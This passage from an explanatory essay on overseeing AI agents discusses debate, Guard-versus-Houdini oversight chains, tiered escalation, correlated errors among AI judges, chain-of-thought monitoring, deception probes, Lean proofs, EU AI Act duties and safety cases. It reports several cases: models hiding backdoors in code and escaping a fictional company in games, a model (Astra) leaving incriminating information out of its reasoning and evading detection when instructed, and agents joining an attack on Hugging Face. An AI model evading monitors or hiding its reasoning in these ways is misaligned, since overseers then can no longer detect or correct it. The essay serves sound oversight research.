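The judge settles the dispute by doing ten additions and checking one invoice, without trusting either agent. Irving and colleagues generalised this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can only do fairly short calculations can check answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes working out who wins many long board games.

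In their much more modest first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and the agents competed to convince it. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These results are little evidence of whether people can judge a debate about a complicated plan.

Perfect debaters might also need an impossible amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the agent arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even if its computing time is limited. This answers the objection about computing, but the result still depends on the judge getting the last small step right. It also assumes that the agents oppose each other, which is harder to rely on than it was in 2018, because hundreds of agents have since joined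 the attack on Hugging Face without anyone telling them to cooperate.

### Chains of overseers

If a weak model can oversee a slightly stronger one, perhaps the stronger one can then oversee the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often such a chain of oversight would succeed. They treated each step as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight.

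They rated the players in each game with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference in ratings:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard whose rating in the game is 400 points lower than the Houdini's wins about one time in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different models. They then fitted lines showing how skill as a Guard or a Houdini rises with general ability, and used them to estimate how well a chain would work.

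| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of oversight across a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being voted out by five villagers, who are the Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further for larger gaps. All four are estimates from the fitted lines, because nobody ran a whole chain.

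Adding links can help, because each Guard then faces a Houdini only a little stronger than itself. But every link has to hold. Take the simple case in which skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. Let $D$ be the total gap in general ability, $n$ the number of links and $A$ the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The chance that the whole chain holds is

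$$P = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - A)/400}}\right)^n$$

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Links | Guard has no advantage | Guard has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 23% |

Every added link makes the chain more likely to fail if the game doesn't favour the Guard. If it does, the first few links help a lot, but after that the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller steps, and even the best chain in this example fails two times in three.

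Which column is more realistic depends on the job. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, models improved faster as Guards than as Houdinis, so longer chains were better for larger gaps. In Backdoor Code, they improved faster as Houdinis, and a single link was best once the gap was large. More capable Houdinis were more likely to write a faulty program that worked at all, but they didn't hide their faults any better.

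These games are far simpler than supervising a real agent. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. The calculation also treats the links as independent, but a model that has fooled its Guard becomes the next Guard, so one early failure could compromise every later link.

Even a good chain might be inadequate if developers rely on it repeatedly. If each use fails with probability $q$ and any failure is permanent, the chance that they still have control falls to one half after $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-q)$ uses. That is about 69 uses when $q$ is 1% and fewer than seven when $q$ is 10%.

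### Passing hard cases upwards

In hospitals, a nurse or junior doctor refers difficult cases to someone more specialised. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, copied this arrangement with AI agents. One program chooses medical roles for a case and another assigns them to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence and its reasons, and recommends whether to pass the case up. If an agent or its tier recommends passing it up, the agents above can accept the case or send it back with comments. A final agent reads everything and makes the decision.

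The system did somewhat better than the single models and other groups of agents in the comparison. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, these were some of the scores:

| Test | Best alternative | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to risky medical prompts | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions about health | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Triage decisions that follow a given ethical aim | 57.1% | 62.0% |
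| Resistance to unsafe requests with images | 89.2% | 90.3% |

The gains are small, and most are about as large as the spread between runs. A clinician's feedback helped more in a separate study, raising accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%.

The experiments in which the researchers removed agents are more relevant to top-level supervision. Performance fell most without the lowest tier and least without the top one. Putting the strongest models at the bottom worked almost as well as using them everywhere. This makes sense because the upper tiers see only the cases that a lower tier escalates. If the first agent confidently misses a dangerous drug interaction, even a highly capable agent above it never receives the case.

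The evidence for this is problematic, however, because the paper defines the test in the removal experiment as a harmfulness score, where lower is safer, but treats higher scores as better. The explanation is still plausible without the experiment. Safety also declined when Kim and colleagues added agents instructed to play down risks and avoid passing cases up, though it declined less than in two rival systems.

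### Mistakes that checkers share

Another checker is useful only if it notices something the others miss. The two reviewers in the Bun translation example were assumed to miss some of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlap. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

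If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then $k$ judges are worth roughly this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel got 72.0% right, barely more than its best member's 71.8%.

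When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, while a calculation that assumes the judges are independent predicts 99.99%. Giving the more accurate judges extra weight hardly helped.

Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreement with the human majority, since the questions can be ambiguous. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found correlated errors in a different panel. The correlation was lower, at 0.21, but still made ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. Ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where the evidence didn't support that.

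Choosing checkers from different companies helps, but it may help less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Using a different kind of AI judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specially for making judgements, and found that the two kinds tended to make mistakes in the same places, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. These overlaps are a bad sign for systems that rely on a higher tier to correct a lower one.

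AI reviewers can still be worth using, as they were for Bun, where they caught mistakes cheaply. But it is wrong to multiply the failure rates of an AI worker and its AI checker as if their failures were independent, because the two can fail together, like a plant controller and a safety system that share a power supply.

Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, so that the people in charge know which mistakes the judges share. A compiler or a test program is a better second check where one exists, since it isn't trained on the same text as the models.

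### Reading what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A person or another model can monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. It can reveal problems that the results don't. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the scores didn't reveal the attack, but some agents had written that the attack was outside their task.

A model's chain of thought is not guaranteed to be complete or true. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo. A year later, OpenAI reported that the chain of thought had become less useful for monitoring its newest model.

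OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes did. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the longer model card, which calls the change a "substantial decrease".

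OpenAI gave two reasons for not being too alarmed. The findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra seemed better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The number of flags can fall because a model misbehaves less or because the monitors catch less of its misbehaviour, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitors caught 80. Forty flags for Astra could mean 50 cases of misbehaviour at the same detection rate, or 100 cases at half the rate. OpenAI also tested directly whether Astra respected security boundaries and found it better than Sol, which makes it more likely that Astra misbehaved less. Still, a company that reports both fewer flags and weaker monitoring needs evidence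 that doesn't come from the monitors. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Another worry was that Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which runs the same stages of calculation several times before writing the next word (Fortune, 2026). More of the work can then happen without leaving any text. Several safety researchers told Fortune they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A standard could help because no company would then lose out to a rival by keeping its models readable. It would need a reliable measure of readability, and OpenAI's tests are an early attempt at one.

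### Looking inside the model

A model's internal calculations are harder to read than its text, but they show more directly what it is doing. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer, and another determined that it ended in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, separately from its way of adding. Inspecting a model's internal calculations can therefore reveal a method that its own explanation leaves out.

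However, the researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even prompts of a few dozen words took hours to analyze, and an agent may work through millions of words.

A quicker method is to train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in a model's internal numbers. The probe needs examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, but nobody has to understand the whole calculation. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that its probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses in its tests while flagging 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers didn't think this was reliable enough as a defence.

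One reason is that deceptive responses may be rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. A probe with these error rates would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and the people checking the alarms would soon face the same problem as Mackworth's clock-watchers. A probe could still help choose which transcripts a person or a slower program should examine first.

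Probes also depend on the examples used to train them. A probe trained to detect deception in short role-playing exercises may not detect it in a long coding task. Testing this requires cases where someone already knows whether the model was deceptive, and such cases are scarce for the most capable models.

### Proofs that a small program can check

When a computer can check a proof, it doesn't matter much whether anybody understands or trusts the model that wrote it. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so exactly that a computer can check every step. A small core program does the checking, and specialists can inspect it thoroughly and then use it for every proof. A person still has to read the statement at the top and make sure it is the right one, but if the core accepts the proof, they can ignore the thousands of lines below it.

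Machine-checked proof is the most convincing case for supervising only the top level. The result holds even if people can't understand the lower layer or read the proof. CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, had already shown that the approach works for serious software. The obstacle was that experts needed years to write such proofs by hand, and AI could reduce that work.

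In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of its Sol model. People worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that none of these proofs contained the word "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of an unproved step.

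The next release was far bigger and less careful. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had no Lean version. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that these results could contain problems.

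OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

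Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors that somebody found in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, which people will take a long time to work through. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have released the machine-checked results first.

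### When the proof and the claim differ

Lean checks the statement in the Lean file, which may not be the statement readers have in mind. On 8 September, OpenAI published its most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, with a Lean proof. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that this proof didn't match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a correct but different solution. OpenAI said its models might have produced two proofs. The result may well stand, but a mathematician who studied the paper was reading an argument that Lean had not checked.

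The same gap is more dangerous in software. Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of patients by urgency, along with a proof that the output is in the right order. A program that deletes every patient from the list meets this requirement, because an empty list is always in order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same patients as the input, each the same number of times. Such conditions are easy to forget because no human programmer would need to be told them.

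Models were already fairly good at proving programs correct in 2025. *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, collected 12,504 exact specifications and tested whether language models could write programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in a language called Dafny, 44% of a different set in Verus and 27% of a third set in Lean. Models have improved a lot since, so these rates are probably out of date. A failed attempt does little harm, because the checker rejects it and the model can try again.

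Good specifications remain scarce. A specification for sorting fits in two lines, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a reply to a customer helpful. For agents that do this kind of work, it is more practical to prove something about the programs around them. A program that refuses any payment above £1,000 can be short enough to prove correct, and the proof holds whatever the agent requests. It doesn't show that a payment of £900 was sensible, and no proof can guarantee that the information going in is true. MCAS, for example, acted on false readings from a faulty sensor.

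### A legal duty to oversee

Companies may not pay for any of these checks unless somebody makes them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
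- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these rules largely match Sterz and colleagues' conditions. They don't say how to meet those conditions, and a law can't make someone notice a rare error at the end of a long shift. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, a test that a company could fail even with a person at every screen.

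The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The technical standards for meeting the act's requirements were late, so companies would have had little guidance.

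A delay won't solve the difficulties that agents raise. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that the act has no category for agents. It regulates systems according to their purpose, so an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that writes and deploys code usually isn't, even though it may be able to do far more damage. In early 2026 the EU's AI Office had still published no guidance specifically about agents.

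Responsibility is also split. Suppose an employer buys a recruitment agent from one company, which built it on another company's model. The model's developer, the company that built the agent and the employer each have different duties. If the agent passes applications to a subagent from yet another company, a recruiter may see only a list of the ten best candidates and may not know that the subagent exists. She can reject anyone on the list, but she can't correct a mistake about a candidate who was left off it unless the agent keeps a record she can inspect.

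An agent may also change after its assessment, for example by building up a memory or gaining new tools. The act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but it is hard to say when a gradual change becomes substantial. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently comply with the act. They recommend two ways of checking below the top layer. Providers should begin with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They should also limit the agent's permissions with controls that run outside the model, where the gatekeeper program sits.

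### Audits and safety cases

An outside auditor can inspect lower layers that the overseer on duty never sees. Some rules already encourage this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to use independent evaluators in many cases. The code is voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the duties behind it since August 2026. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, though it doesn't require an audit. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress passes national ones. This makes it harder for the company to oppose such rules later, though a cynic might see it as damage control, since OpenAI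 had disclosed the Hugging Face incident only weeks before.

How much an audit can find depends on how much the auditor can examine. If a fraction $q$ of an agent's transcripts contain a serious problem, an auditor who reads $n$ at random finds at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, reading 300 gives a 26% chance of finding a bad one, and reading about 3,000 gives a 95% chance. Auditors can improve these odds by reading suspicious transcripts first, with AI help in choosing them if necessary, but using AI reintroduces the errors that AI checkers share. Auditors must also be able to recognise a problem and be independent enough to report it. The FAA had legal authority over the 737 MAX but knew too little about MCAS to use that authority well.

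A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

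The main claim about a company's coding agent might be that it won't damage systems outside the company. The developer could support this with three arguments: the agent can't reach those systems, it rarely tries to, and monitors would catch an attempt in time. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as the results of outside experts attacking the sandbox. Readers can then see which argument the claim depends on most, and challenge that argument, much more easily than they could from a list of passed tests.

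But people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard. The official review found that those responsible had treated the work as a paperwork exercise, because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for so long was safe anyway. AI developers could make the same mistake with a model that has passed all its tests. Whoever reviews the case should try to prove it wrong, and should have the power to delay the system.

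A safety case also goes out of date. If the coding agent's developer replaces the model with one whose reasoning is harder to monitor, as Astra's is, the first two arguments may still hold, but the third needs new evidence, and somebody has to notice this before the new model starts work.
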